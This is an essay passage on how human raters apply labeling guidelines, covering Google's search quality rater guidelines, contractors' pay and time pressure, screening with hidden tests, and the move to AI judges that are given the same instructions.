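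Raters could settle much of the rating from the guidelines in the examples so far, but only because Google had already sorted the meanings. For most queries the rater has to sort them, and Google gives no percentages for "many", "some" or "fewer". A rater who has never heard of the insurance company might put it in the same category as the aircraft. The company's homepage would then drop from Highly Meets to Slightly Meets, two steps on a five-point scale, although the rater's opinion of the page itself hadn't changed. Google tries to limit this by telling raters to research queries and to lean towards treating interpretations as reasonable.

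The rater also has to guess what people want to know. Someone who means the planet may want its distance from the Sun, photographs, or a way to find it in tonight's sky. The page may be very helpful to someone who wants the distance and useless to someone who wants to find the planet in the sky. A Highly Meets rating differs from a Moderately Meets rating only in that the page is "very helpful" rather than "helpful".

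Google's rules sometimes override a rater's best guess about what most searchers want, so a rater who guesses correctly and rates accordingly could still give a label that Google considers wrong. For the query "micheal jordan", raters must respect the spelling and assume that the user wants one of the many people with that name. They should treat Michael Jordan, the basketball player, as an unlikely minor interpretation, though plenty of people who type this are presumably looking for him. But they should treat "Byonce knowles" as an obvious misspelling of the singer's name. For queries such as "breast", raters should assume that the user wants health or anatomical information, even if many users want pornography.

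### Queries meant to reach a particular site

Many people use a search engine to get to a website they already have in mind. They type "yahoo mail", "walmart.com" or a misspelled web address. If this intent is clear, the site they want gets a Fully Meets rating, even if its Page Quality is very low, because Google believes people may search for any website they like. For the query "amazon", Amazon's website fully meets the need, while directions to its corporate office fail to meet it.

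A rater who misunderstands what the user wants can misjudge every result on the page. Most people in Kansas City who search for "chase" want the website of Chase, the bank, or a nearby branch. A rater who reads the query as an ordinary English word might rate a dictionary definition Highly Meets. Google uses this definition as an example of Slightly Meets, because very few people are looking for it. The rater has applied the scale properly but to the wrong meaning, so rechecking the definition wouldn't reveal the mistake.

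A rater in the United States would probably recognise Chase, but seems more likely to miss a query for a small company whose name is also a common word. Google does not give a figure for how often raters miss such queries, but they have evidently had trouble with dictionary results. Google says on its blog that it sometimes changes the guidelines to improve ratings on concepts that raters find especially challenging, and its example is guidance added in 2020 on when a dictionary or encyclopedia result is useful. That guidance covers all sorts of queries, such as "cafeteria", where most people want somewhere to eat, so it is only indirect evidence about queries for a particular site.

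Google reports that raters sometimes ask whether every result for a query that is a working web address must be rated either Fully Meets or Fails to Meet. The answer is no, because someone who types "potterybarn.com" may be glad to find discount codes or reviews of the shop.

People who type "target" may want the retailer's website or the nearest store, so Google tells raters not to give Fully Meets to a result that satisfies only one of these. Google lists the computer company as the dominant interpretation of "apple" but gives no example ratings for that query. A rater could follow the "amazon" example and give Apple's homepage Fully Meets, or follow the "target" example and give it Highly Meets, since Apple also has shops.

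### How Google uses the ratings

Google uses raters to test changes to its search engine before launching them. In a side-by-side test, a rater sees two sets of results for the same query, one from the current version of Search and one from the proposed version, and judges how helpful each set is. Google made more than 4,800 changes to Search in the year before its blog post, but it does not say how many it tested this way.

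Ratings do not directly affect a page's position in search results. Google tells raters that no single rating can move a page up or down, and that people could never rate every page on the web. But it says ratings help improve search engines "by providing examples of helpful and unhelpful results for different searches".

This sounds like training data, although Google doesn't use that term there or name the systems involved. Rijo explicitly describes the ratings as data for both testing and training rankings. The two accounts are compatible. One rating has no effect on the page it concerns, but a ranking system trained on many ratings would apply what it learned to pages no rater has seen, much as a reward model generalizes from labelers' choices.

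If many raters misread the guidelines in the same way, their ratings could make search results worse even if Google used them only to test changes. For example, if many raters scored dictionary definitions too highly, a change that moved definitions up the page would look like an improvement, and Google might launch it.

### Revisions since 2011

Website owners first saw the full guidelines in 2011, when a 125-page version leaked. Google published a complete 160-page version in November 2015, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Publishes The Full Version Of The Search Quality Rating Guidelines* (2015).

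The rater guidelines shrank from 175 pages in 2020 to 172 in 2021 and 167 in July 2022, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Updates Search Quality Raters Guidelines On July 28th* (2022). The 2022 revision narrowed YMYL to topics that need a high level of accuracy to prevent significant harm. That December, Google (2022) added experience to E-A-T, making it E-E-A-T. In November 2023, it simplified the definitions on the Needs Met scale and added guidance on forums and short videos. Tucker (2023), writing for Google's search quality team, described none of these changes as a major shift.

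The largest recent expansion came in January 2025, when the guidelines grew from 170 pages to 181. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gain 11 New Pages* (2025) reports that much of the new material concerned spam. Google also expanded its advice on minor interpretations. It did not give a reason for the additions, but raters may have found these categories difficult.

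The September 2025 edition is one page longer. It adds examples for AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google displays with its search results, and explicitly lists elections and voting information as YMYL topics. A Google spokesperson told Search Engine Land that the update "makes no change to our rating guidance" (*Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples*, 2025). Raters therefore judge a language model's text on a scale that Google designed for web results. In one example, which is probably new, a user in Las Vegas searches for "how much does a camel cost". Google rates the overview as Moderately Meets because it is a helpful starting point but does not fully address what someone in Las Vegas might want to know.

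The September 2025 edition was still current in April 2026, according to TheGuideX's *Google Quality Rater Guidelines in 2026* (2026), and Google does not appear to have released another by November.

### Differences from RLHF instructions

Google's guidelines are far longer than the published excerpt from InstructGPT's instructions. More than 20 pages cover Needs Met alone, mostly through worked examples that usually give the query, the likely intent, a result, a rating and an explanation. The examples give raters precedents for many hard cases, but raters have to remember the right one, and the "amazon" and "target" examples suggest different ratings for a case like "apple". Google also admits that the guidelines do not cover everything. It says that raters who truly believe a page is of high or low quality for a reason the guidelines don't mention should rate it that way and explain why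 in a comment box.

Google is also clearer about whose preferences count. A May 2019 edition of its guidelines, supplied to a US House committee in Genius Media Group's *Written Statement for the Record* (2019), has a section headed "Raters Must Represent the User". Under the current edition, raters must represent people in their "rating locale" (the language and region of the task) and leave out their own opinions and preferences. InstructGPT's labelers, by contrast, could consult their own preferences in borderline cases. In Coyne's terms, Needs Met ratings are mostly *evidence* about what other people want. Page Quality ratings are closer to *extension*, since Google's standards determine what a good page is.

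Less is public about how people become raters. The guidelines contain no entry test, and for some questions they refer raters to the outside companies that employ them. A specialist in search engine optimisation, the business of getting websites to rank higher, applied successfully and described the job in Zyppy's *I Secretly Worked As A Google Search Quality Rater (You Can Too)*. OpenAI's and DeepMind's papers give more detail on how the companies screened or trained their labelers. But Google's current guidelines, unlike most recent labeling instructions, are public in full and include a log of recent changes. Google also encourages website owners to use the ideas in the guidelines to assess their own pages.

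A researcher could also check a search rating by asking the person who typed the query what they wanted. Raters see only the query and sometimes a map of the user's location. For "chase", one searcher's answer would probably be enough to reveal the rater's mistake. For "mercury", one answer would be less informative. A searcher who wanted the insurance company could confirm that some people mean that, but the page about the planet would still deserve its Highly Meets, because the rating covers everyone who might type the word. The researcher would need to ask many searchers to find out how common each meaning is.

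RLHF prompts, like search queries, come from somebody, and Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote their own. But people who know what they wanted may not know whether they got it. A searcher can tell Google that "symptoms of dehydration" was a request for medical information and still be unable to judge whether the resulting page is accurate.

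## How contractors applied guidelines under time limits

Some contractors had three minutes to rate each of Google's AI answers. Google's search guidelines are 182 pages long, and reading them at two minutes a page would take about six hours, as long as rating 120 answers. Contractors on such deadlines can rarely look anything up, so their ratings depend a lot on how much of a guideline they remember.

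Google hires these contractors through outside companies such as Appen, Accenture, Telus and GlobalLogic. The Nation (2025) reports an estimate that up to 12,000 people work on Google's AI products through seven to ten such companies. Google said in 2023 that it did not employ the contractors and that the outside companies decided their pay, hours and tasks.

Most of the evidence about contractors' working conditions comes from the workers themselves, often through a union that was campaigning for better pay. The main accounts of how AI laboratories treated labelers come from the researchers who ran the projects. Both groups had reasons to portray the work in a particular way.

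### Minutes per task

For *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, Alba (2023) spoke to six of Google's contract workers and obtained some of the instructions for rating AI answers. Contractors sometimes had as little as three minutes to decide how helpful an answer was, based on factors such as how specific, current and coherent it was. In the same time, they also had to check that it was not offensive or misleading.

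The instructions partly allowed for the time limits. Contractors could judge whether an answer was misleading from their "current knowledge or quick web search", and did not have to do "a rigorous fact check" when rating helpfulness. A contractor who missed a false claim after a quick search may have followed the guideline correctly. In one of its examples, Google treated it as a minor error when an answer to "Who is Michael Jackson?" dated the film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988. Google told Alba that some contractors who worried about accuracy may have been rating other qualities, such as tone, and that it had other ways of improving accuracy. But the contractors said they did not know where their feedback went, so they may not have known which purpose their ratings served.

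Ed Stackhouse, who had rated for Google for ten years, wrote in *Statement from Ed Stackhouse* (2023) that raters often had only two or three minutes for a task that took ten minutes to verify. The documents Alba obtained support the three-minute figure, but the ten minutes is Stackhouse's own estimate.

Two years later, other workers had similar complaints. The Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 of them for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. Of those surveyed, 69% had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of this group felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. One Telus worker had five minutes to check whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even if the video lasted three hours. A former worker on Outlier, a labeling platform owned by Scale AI, had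 to read, grade and comment on an essay-length text in five minutes.

The researchers recruited people through social media and worker networks, and unhappy workers may have been more likely to respond. So the percentages could be quite different for labelers in general.

### Pay and unpaid time

Stackhouse earned $14.50 an hour in September 2023, less than his daughter earned at a fast-food restaurant. The Alphabet Workers Union said that raters had received their first raise that January but still earned less than $15, Google's minimum for many other contractors. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers*, a newsletter article, reports instead that Google raised the base wage for search and advertising raters to $15.

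GlobalLogic paid more for its "super raters", who included writers and teachers. According to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*, they first earned $28 to $32 an hour, but GlobalLogic later hired others through smaller firms at $18 to $22. The median pay in the union's 2025 survey was $15 an hour. Pay was far lower on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people choose small tasks from a website. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2023), US lawmakers cited an estimated median of $1.77 an hour.

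Contractors on an hourly rate can also go unpaid for some of their time. The Telus worker who reviewed videos believed the company paid only for the estimated time, so ten minutes on a five-minute task would count as five. At $14 an hour, this would reduce the real rate to $7. On some Outlier projects, a task expired when its time ran out, and the worker got nothing. One worker described having two hours to provoke an AI system into misbehaving, with no pay if it did not.

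Workers paid only for the estimated time lose a little with every extra minute, because that minute is unpaid. Workers whose task may expire lose all their pay for it if they miss the deadline, but nothing before then, so they might read carefully at first and then rush to submit any answer at all.

### What happened to those who fell behind

Stackhouse wrote that an automated system could lock raters out for working too slowly, leaving them without paid work for days or weeks. Raters could return a task if its time limit was too short, but returning too many could also get them locked out. Google disputed that an AI system automatically flagged workers for exceeding time targets, and said Appen was responsible for performance reviews. Appen did not respond to Alba's questions.

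In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 31% of respondents said a company had suspended them, and 88% of those received no pay while suspended. One former Outlier worker lost access for three months for allegedly breaking community guidelines. The company's reply looked like a template. After a manager intervened and restored the account, the worker concluded that an automated system had probably flagged it by mistake.

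Workers also felt pressure that was not in the written rules. One worker at a GlobalLogic subcontractor recalled the person in charge of Google's rating projects telling staff to get their times down or lose their jobs, because the company had not yet secured the project. Another said nobody knew whether they were ahead of or behind their colleagues.

Complaining could also be risky. In May 2023, Stackhouse wrote to Congress that the required speed could make Bard "faulty" and "dangerous". The next month, Appen dismissed six raters, citing business conditions. They filed a complaint alleging that Appen had fired them for organising, and were reinstated before the end of June. In September 2025, Outlook Business reported that GlobalLogic had dismissed more than 200 workers amid disputes over pay and conditions. Fortune (2025) covered a complaint from earlier that year alleging that GlobalLogic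 had illegally silenced workers who discussed pay. These disputes were mainly about labour rights, but they may have made raters less willing to report that a deadline was too short or an instruction unclear.

### Rating answers outside one's knowledge

Alba reported that contractors without specialist training were judging answers about medication doses and state laws. One example in their instructions covered the evidence a rater could use to check the dose of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. A contractor might find the usual dose with a quick search, but would need more medical knowledge to tell whether it suited a patient with kidney disease.

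Under an earlier guideline, GlobalLogic's raters were to skip tasks for which they lacked "critical expertise", for example in coding or mathematics. In December 2024, GlobalLogic passed on a new instruction from Google, quoted by Android Authority, to "not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". Raters were instead to rate the parts they understood.

Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a niche cardiology question. Suppose the answer explains a rare heart condition clearly but recommends the wrong drug. A rater with no medical training who follows the new instruction may rate it highly because it is well organised and responds to the question. That rating may look like approval of the whole answer unless it also records that nobody checked the drug.

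Non-experts can be useful raters of specialist answers because they are better placed than a cardiologist to notice when an explanation is too technical for an ordinary patient. But Google would need to separate this judgment from a judgment of medical accuracy, and a single overall rating combines them.

Companies did not always use the experts they had. One worker with a PhD told the union's researchers that a contractor had recruited biology experts and then given almost all of them the same work as everyone else. More than 80% of the survey's respondents said that at least once a month they received tasks they were not adequately trained for, and 20% said this happened several times a day.

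### Screening and hidden tests

Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) write in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* that companies commonly send labelers a PDF of instructions and put them to work immediately, with no feedback or chance to ask questions. The companies check quality after the labels are in. Eckman and colleagues recommend that labelers pass a test on gold labels before they start and report ambiguous instructions early.

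Scale used a more elaborate system to check labelers' work in the 2019 experiments by Ziegler and colleagues. It first taught the task to a few trusted labelers and collected items on which several of them agreed. It then mixed these items into the work of a larger group of freelancers, who could not at first tell which items were tests. Freelancers who did badly on the hidden items lost access to the task. Scale also sometimes checked labels against a small number of the researchers' own.

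This system is better at detecting people who click at random than people who misread a guideline. Items became tests when the trusted labelers agreed on them, so the tests probably left out many of the hard cases where a guideline is ambiguous. A freelancer could misunderstand those cases and still pass.

Consensus tests can remove labelers who read the guideline correctly. Suppose the trusted labelers all take "honest about uncertainty" to mean "sounds tentative", and six of 20 hidden items resemble the question about freezing milk. A freelancer who reads the line as its author meant it will match them on at most 14 items, or 70%, and fail a 75% threshold, while one who shares the misreading can score 100%. The company would then have labelers who usually agree with each other but misinterpret the guideline.

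Ziegler and colleagues' labelers may have shared a standard for judging Reddit summaries that the researchers did not share. According to the paper's appendix, when choosing one of four summaries, labelers agreed with each other 46% of the time but with the researchers only 38% of the time. But the 38% figure has a margin of error of five percentage points, and the paper's main text gives 46% as the rate of agreement with the researchers. For cheerful story continuations, the appendix reports that labelers agreed with the researchers more often than with each other.

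The value of hidden tests also depends on whether labelers can learn from them. Half of the respondents to the 2025 survey found the standards for staying in good standing somewhat unclear, and another 36% found them very unclear. Some workers never learned why a company had rejected their work. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas described a 97% accuracy target, little training, and documents that did not cover the range of answers raters had to judge. A former Outlier worker with business expertise said that a reviewer without that expertise had marked down a response. Managers advised the worker to raise the average by doing more tasks instead of appealing.

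Instructions could also change during a project. A fact checker in Florida described three or four revisions in quick succession and guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of bad or unusable work. If a company revises a rule without updating its hidden tests, labelers who follow the new rule will fail them.

### OpenAI's more closely supervised labelers

Ziegler and colleagues needed labels quickly because they collected comparisons while training the model. Training paused when too few labels had arrived. By the time Scale identified a poor labeler, the reward model might already have learned from that person's choices. The researchers concluded that data quality was probably the main limit on their results and that collecting labels during training had made the data worse. They also observed that labelers who mainly checked summaries for copied text could work quickly.

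The researchers did not collect a slower set of labels for comparison, so they could not measure how much the hurry affected the labels. Even their experiments that did not need immediate labels used the same fast process.

OpenAI's next summarisation project, in 2020, collected comparisons in large batches. OpenAI hired labelers through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies, Scale and Lionbridge, and paid them by the hour, which removed the direct reward for rushing. But to stay on the project after a paid training period, labelers had to meet a minimum standard for both speed and agreement with the researchers.

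The researchers also slowed labelers down by having them write what they understood each summary to mean before seeing the original Reddit post. Someone who has already read the post can fill in a missing detail without noticing, so this step revealed ambiguities that an ordinary comparison could miss. Labelers then recorded their preference and their confidence on a nine-point scale.

Between 10% and 20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool, which let the researchers compare people's answers. They met with labelers to discuss disagreements, and they repeated the same kind of comparison in most batches to check whether the labelers' standards were gradually changing. Discussion seems to have helped the researchers themselves, who agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Some of the higher agreement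 may have come from deference to a persuasive colleague.

The reward model did not improve when the researchers left out workers who agreed with them less often, and it got worse when they left out labels that workers had given with low confidence. This suggests that a labeler who often disagrees with the researchers can still provide useful information. It doesn't show that screening is useless, because all these workers had passed the initial screening.

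The InstructGPT team hired labelers through Upwork and Scale after testing how often applicants agreed with the researchers when flagging sensitive text and ranking answers. The soft cutoff was 75% agreement on each task. Applicants also wrote answers to sensitive prompts, and the team looked for an average score of about 6 out of 7, then made the final choices subjectively. Comparing applicants with the researchers avoided the circularity of judging labelers by the consensus of other labelers, but it favoured people who already thought like the researchers.

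Of about 40 labelers, 19 answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. All 19 agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do, and 17 thought their pay was fair. Six found the work repetitive. The answers are much more positive than those in the union's survey, but each group of respondents was small and self-selected, and OpenAI had chosen its labelers carefully.

InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another on roughly 73% of comparisons. Some disagreement is reasonable when two responses are equally good, but labelers can also each feel sure of what a guideline means and apply it differently. They then have no reason to ask a question, so their answers about clarity are more informative when compared with their labels.

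Scale supplied labelers for all three OpenAI projects and also owns Outlier, so the quality of the work probably depends a good deal on what each client requests and pays for, as well as on the labeling company.

### How the incentives change reading

Survey researchers divide answering a question into four stages: understanding it, recalling relevant information, forming a judgment and choosing a response. People can skip stages, and Eckman and colleagues suggest that labelers may have the same problems as survey respondents. Each pressure contractors described makes a different shortcut attractive.

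Labelers are more likely to skim when they have a deadline. They may read only the first paragraph of each answer and assume the rest is similar, or read the guideline's bold headings and miss an exception below them. A labeler who understands the safety rule can still miss a dangerous claim in the last paragraph of an answer about medication. Clearer wording in the guideline would not prevent this mistake, because the labeler knew the rule but did not read the claim.

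High volume encourages labelers to replace the guideline with a shorter version. After 100 tasks, "prefer the more truthful answer unless the other is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful and not about a high-stakes subject" may have become "prefer the truthful one". The short version gives the right label in most cases, so hidden tests rarely reveal the difference. Labelers can also keep using it after the guideline changes. One GlobalLogic worker had spent about a year becoming skilled at evaluating a language model before the company started assigning completely different tasks each day, and people in that position have little time to form new habits.

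Consensus scoring encourages labelers to guess what others will choose. A labeler who thinks B is better but expects most people to prefer A has a financial reason to choose A. Ziegler and colleagues noticed a related problem in an early version of their project, where labelers rated outputs from 1 to 10. If most ratings were 7 or 8, a labeler could game the quality check with a simple strategy, such as always giving a 7. The researchers switched to asking labelers to pick the best of four outputs.

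Labelers can have an incentive to rush even when hidden tests are accurate, because the company gains most of the benefit of careful work while the labeler bears most of the burden. Suppose one task in 20 is a test, and a labeler gets 80% of tasks right in three minutes each or 90% right in ten. Over 100 tasks, careful work takes almost 12 hours longer and produces ten more correct labels. But only five of the tasks are tests, so the labeler avoids an average of only half a failed test.

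Labelers can also protect their records by returning difficult tasks. More than 60% of respondents in the union's survey said they at least occasionally skipped or escalated tasks because the estimated time was too short, and 33% said they did so frequently every week. This may improve the labels they submit, but if careful labelers return the long and complicated answers, those answers will go to people more willing to rush.

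### Handing the task to a chatbot

A labeler short on time can also paste both answers into a chatbot and submit its choice. The chatbot is fast and can write a plausible explanation if the company asks for one. The company then pays for a human label but gets a label from an AI judge it did not select or test.

A label that a hurried labeler gets from a chatbot may depart further from the guideline than one from an official AI judge, which normally receives the guideline in its prompt. The labeler may paste in only the question and the two answers, perhaps because the guideline is long or confidential, and the chatbot will then apply its own general standards for a good answer. Hidden tests might not reveal this if the chatbot usually agrees with the expected labels. Labelers who use the same chatbot would also tend to make the same mistakes, which would raise their agreement rate while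 making their labels less independent.

AI-written text is hard to trace once it has entered this kind of work. One of Google's raters had to evaluate an answer that began with a phrase about a "knowledge cutoff in September 2021", which Alba linked to OpenAI's GPT-4. Google said that it had not trained Bard on data from ChatGPT. A contractor could have pasted the text in, since Accenture's workers were writing as many creative responses for Bard as they could each day. It could also have come from the web or from a model that Google was using for comparison, and Alba did not establish which source was the right one.

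Some labelers may start from a chatbot's answer and check it themselves. Eckman and colleagues describe a similar experiment, in which people saw a table of a company's carbon emissions and a figure that an AI had extracted from it. In one example, the table gave emissions of 533 and the AI's figure was 523. Participants had to say whether the AI was right and, if not, enter the correct number. The researchers concluded that such suggestions can cause automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. Participants could check the AI's figure against the table, but a labeler who asks a chatbot which of two essays is more helpful has no number to check the answer against.

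### Experiments on labeling conditions

Eckman and colleagues also report an experiment in which researchers collected labels for offensive language and hate speech using five designs of the labeling screen. Depending on the design, labelers marked between 52% and 59% of posts as offensive and between 27% and 34% as hate speech. The researchers then trained models on the different sets of labels. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to a model's accuracy on each category, ranged from 77% to 80% for offensive language and from 68% to 70% for hate speech.

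A seven-point difference in labels is large for a change of screen design, although its effect on the trained models was smaller. The order of the tasks may explain part of it. Eckman and colleagues cite work that found the previous item can affect the next judgment in either direction. After a vicious post, a labeler may see a mildly rude one as harmless, or may judge it harshly too. Eckman and colleagues also say that fatigue can make labels worse during a session, and recommend showing items to each labeler in a different random order.

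Longer, more detailed instructions can also help labelers agree, at least when they have time to read them. In the hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues, people with detailed guidelines agreed far more often than those with a short definition. The experiment did not vary the deadline, so we don't know from it whether a long guideline would still help someone with three minutes per task. A long guideline might do worse than a short one if labelers remember different parts of it.

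These comparisons also don't isolate the effect of pay. Higher pay could make labelers more careful because they have more to lose, but it could also make them more anxious to match the consensus. OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project paid by the hour, but it differed from the 2019 project in too many other ways to show the effect of hourly pay.

To separate these causes, researchers could give labelers the same guideline and pairs of answers, randomly assign them deadlines of three or ten minutes, and pay half of each group by the task and half by the hour. The guideline's author would need to provide gold labels for the pairs, and some of those labels would have to depend on an exception deep in the text. A short questionnaire afterwards could show whether labelers who got those pairs wrong had forgotten the exception, misunderstood it or never read it.

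Many companies already time every task and could learn something from those records. Eckman and colleagues recommend recording the time spent on each item and any changes of answer. But simply comparing fast and slow labels could mislead, because hard items take longer and experienced labelers are often both faster and more accurate.

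## Giving the same instructions to an AI judge

An AI judge receives the guideline with every item, whereas a hurried contractor may not reread it. If labelers' mistakes came mainly from haste and forgetting, AI judges should have removed most of them. But putting a badly worded guideline in a prompt doesn't make it clearer, and a model can also learn labelers' habits from their existing labels.

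### How the work moved to models

Anthropic's Constitutional AI, published in December 2022, was an early example of using an AI judge. People still compared answers for helpfulness, but a model compared them for harmlessness using short written principles. Lee, Phatale and colleagues credit it in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024) as the first attempt at reinforcement learning from AI feedback, but note that it did not directly compare AI labels with human ones.

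*Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2024) reports that Microsoft's Bing search engine has used language models, alongside expert labelers, for most of its offline quality measurements since late 2022. In August 2023, OpenAI described using GPT-4 to apply content moderation policies in place of people and to test the wording of those policies. Policy experts labeled a small set of examples, GPT-4 labeled the same examples from the policy text, and the experts looked through the disagreements for unclear wording they could fix.

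Lower cost was a large part of the appeal of AI judges. Lee and colleagues at Google estimated that labeling a pair of summaries cost $0.06 with an AI and $0.67 with a human. These estimates left out the cost of training labelers and setting up the AI system. They trained one summarisation model on each kind of label, and people liked the two models' summaries equally.

Developers later gave AI judges rubrics, which are lists of separate criteria, often written for a single question. In HealthBench, a set of about 5,000 medical conversations that OpenAI released in 2025, clinicians wrote the criteria and a model decides whether each answer meets them. In 2026, Alloula, Licini and colleagues wrote in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* that large-scale safety evaluations depend almost entirely on AI judges.

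People still write the guidelines, supply gold labels and audit samples of the model's labels. At Bing, trained assessors relabel some of the model's recent work every week. Thomas and colleagues report that the disagreement rate rarely changes much, and that when it does, staff side with the model as often as with the assessors.

### From guideline text to a score

Lee and colleagues used PaLM 2, a Google language model, as their judge. Each prompt began with instructions, sometimes followed by worked examples. Then came a Reddit post, two summaries of it and the words "Preferred Summary=", so that the natural next word was "1" or "2". The researchers took the log-probability that the model assigned to each number and rescaled the pair to add up to 1. If the log-probabilities were −0.4 and −1.2, for example, the calculation would be:

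P(summary 1) = exp(−0.4) / (exp(−0.4) + exp(−1.2)) = 0.69

Models often favour an answer because of its position, so the researchers swapped the summaries, ran the prompt again and averaged the results. A summary that scored 0.69 in one position and 0.55 in the other would get a final label of 0.62. The reward model would learn from a split of 0.62 to 0.38, whereas a labeler's click would record only a win. The split keeps some information about close calls, although the probability of a word is not necessarily a good measure of how much better one summary is.

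In some versions, the researchers had the model explain which summary was better, added its explanation to the prompt, and then collected the probabilities.

Lee and colleagues also tried training without a reward model. The judge rated each new answer from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. The judge therefore used the instructions throughout training, not just to produce labels beforehand. People preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over those from a model trained the usual way with a judge of the same size. The researchers suggest that a reward model doesn't fully capture the judge's preferences, and that it goes out of date as the model in training changes.

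With a rubric, the developer must also decide whether to give the judge one criterion at a time or all of them together. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) mainly uses separate judgments, partly to avoid halo effects, where a good impression of one quality raises the ratings of others. According to *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), a judge's verdict on one criterion can change depending on which other criteria are in the prompt, even when its wording stays the same.

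### How labelers' misreadings can reach a judge

The most direct way to give an AI judge the same instructions is to put the guidelines written for people straight into its prompt, as Kim et al. (2025) did in *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators*. Any ambiguity in the guidelines remains. An AI judge that received InstructGPT's advice about "extraneous extra context" would have the same two defensible readings of the nursing cover letter as a labeler.

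An AI judge normally gets only the written guidelines, so it also misses whatever labelers learned elsewhere, such as in training sessions and chat rooms. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a codebook (a guideline for classifying texts) about credit-claiming. After several rounds of training and revision, coders reached an agreement of 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa. Independent coders who worked from the released codebook reached only about 0.43. Much of the first group's shared understanding was apparently missing from the codebook.

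One remedy, used in *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026), is to revise the guidelines in rounds. The model labels some documents, and the researchers compare its labels with gold labels and change the guidelines before the next round.

When developers train a judge on human labels, it can also learn the labelers' misreadings of the guidelines. To test what models learn from such training, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, took codebooks for political texts and moved each definition to a different label, so that the definition of a rally might belong to the label "march". On news reports about protests, Mistral-7B, a small open model, followed the new definitions 11% of the time and gave the original label 56% of the time. Training two small models on the human labels increased their use of the original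 labels in all six combinations of model and dataset, by 5 to 29 percentage points, but clearly improved adherence to the new definitions in only one.

The test is harsh because the altered codebook contradicts the ordinary meaning of "march". But a company that revises a definition and keeps its old labels creates a milder version of the same conflict. Past labels can have this effect even without training, if the developer includes similar labeled items in the prompt as examples. In two of Mishra and colleagues' three datasets, such examples helped a lot, but copying the most common label among the examples achieved 74% to 93% of the improvement.

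Some contractors may have supplied training data of this kind. WIRED reported in September 2025 that, according to internal documents, GlobalLogic seemed to be using Google's raters to train a system that could rate answers automatically and eventually replace the raters. If so, the system would have learned from ratings they made under the deadlines and shifting instructions they complained about. Even an AI judge that wasn't specially trained to rate answers has usually been through RLHF. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, suggest that RLHF is the likely source of AI judges' preference for longer answers.

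Labelers' mistakes can also reach an AI judge in a less obvious way, through the choice of prompt. Developers often try several wordings and keep the one whose labels best match people's. *PReMISE* (2026), a method for checking rubrics, includes a test of whether a rubric helps a judge predict human preferences. Choosing prompts by their agreement with people works well if the labels are right. But suppose one pair in five resembles the question about freezing milk, and labelers choose the hedging answer on 70% of those pairs because they misread the line about uncertainty. On those pairs, prompt X always leads the judge to choose the direct answer, as the guideline's author intended, while prompt Y always leads it to choose the hedging answer. Both prompts match labelers on 75% of the other pairs. Overall agreement is then 66% for prompt X and 74% for prompt Y, so the developer picks Y,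 and the judge makes the labelers' mistake on all of the pairs like the milk question instead of 70% of them.

### How much detailed instructions add

Lee and colleagues measured what the guideline itself contributes. In the short version of their summarisation prompt, they told the model that it was an expert rater and asked which summary was better. In the detailed version, they defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, the same four headings that OpenAI had used when its labelers scored summaries. Overall quality could even include other qualities "you feel are important". They then counted how often the judge chose the same answer as human labelers:

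| Task | Short question | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 76.1% | 77.4% |
| Helpfulness | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Harmlessness | 69.4% | 70.1% |

Each task had 3,000 to 4,000 comparisons, so each percentage has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, and the changes for helpfulness and harmlessness could easily be due to chance. The choice of model mattered far more, since agreement on summaries ranged from 62.7% with the smallest version of PaLM 2 to 78.0% with the largest. Adding eight worked examples to the detailed summary prompt reduced agreement to 69.8%.

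Lee and colleagues suspect that detailed instructions helped more with summaries because judging them is a more complex task. The judge may also have already had a fairly similar idea of a good answer. The experiment could not show whether the judge followed the instructions, because the researchers compared it with the labelers and not with the people who wrote the guideline. If the labelers had largely ignored a criterion, a judge that applied it faithfully would have agreed with them less. The summary test also included only pairs on which the labeler had been very confident, and in many of those the better summary was probably obvious even without a definition of coverage.

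Small gains in a judge's agreement with people may still improve the model trained on its labels. Lee and colleagues trained one model on labels from the short prompt and another on labels from the detailed prompt with explanations. The first set of labels agreed with people 76.1% of the time, and the second 78.0%. People preferred the second model's summaries 59% of the time, or 55% after an adjustment for length. The researchers caution that this compares only two models.

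Later studies have also had mixed results. *CQA-Eval* (2025) compared GPT-4o with medical experts on long clinical answers and found that detailed annotation instructions did not consistently increase agreement. They could help with correctness, but simpler instructions worked better for relevance. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics without human labels made AI judges agree more with one another but no more with people. The clarifications evidently settled some questions, but not necessarily the way people would have.

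### Tests that change the criteria

Most guidelines define a good or safe answer roughly as a model's developers do, so a judge could label answers correctly without using the guidelines. To test whether judges use them, Alloula and colleagues changed the definition of "unsafe" for 13 judges, including general models such as GPT-5.2 and others built for safety work. They used prompts that people had already classified by topic and severity, so they could work out the correct label under any definition.

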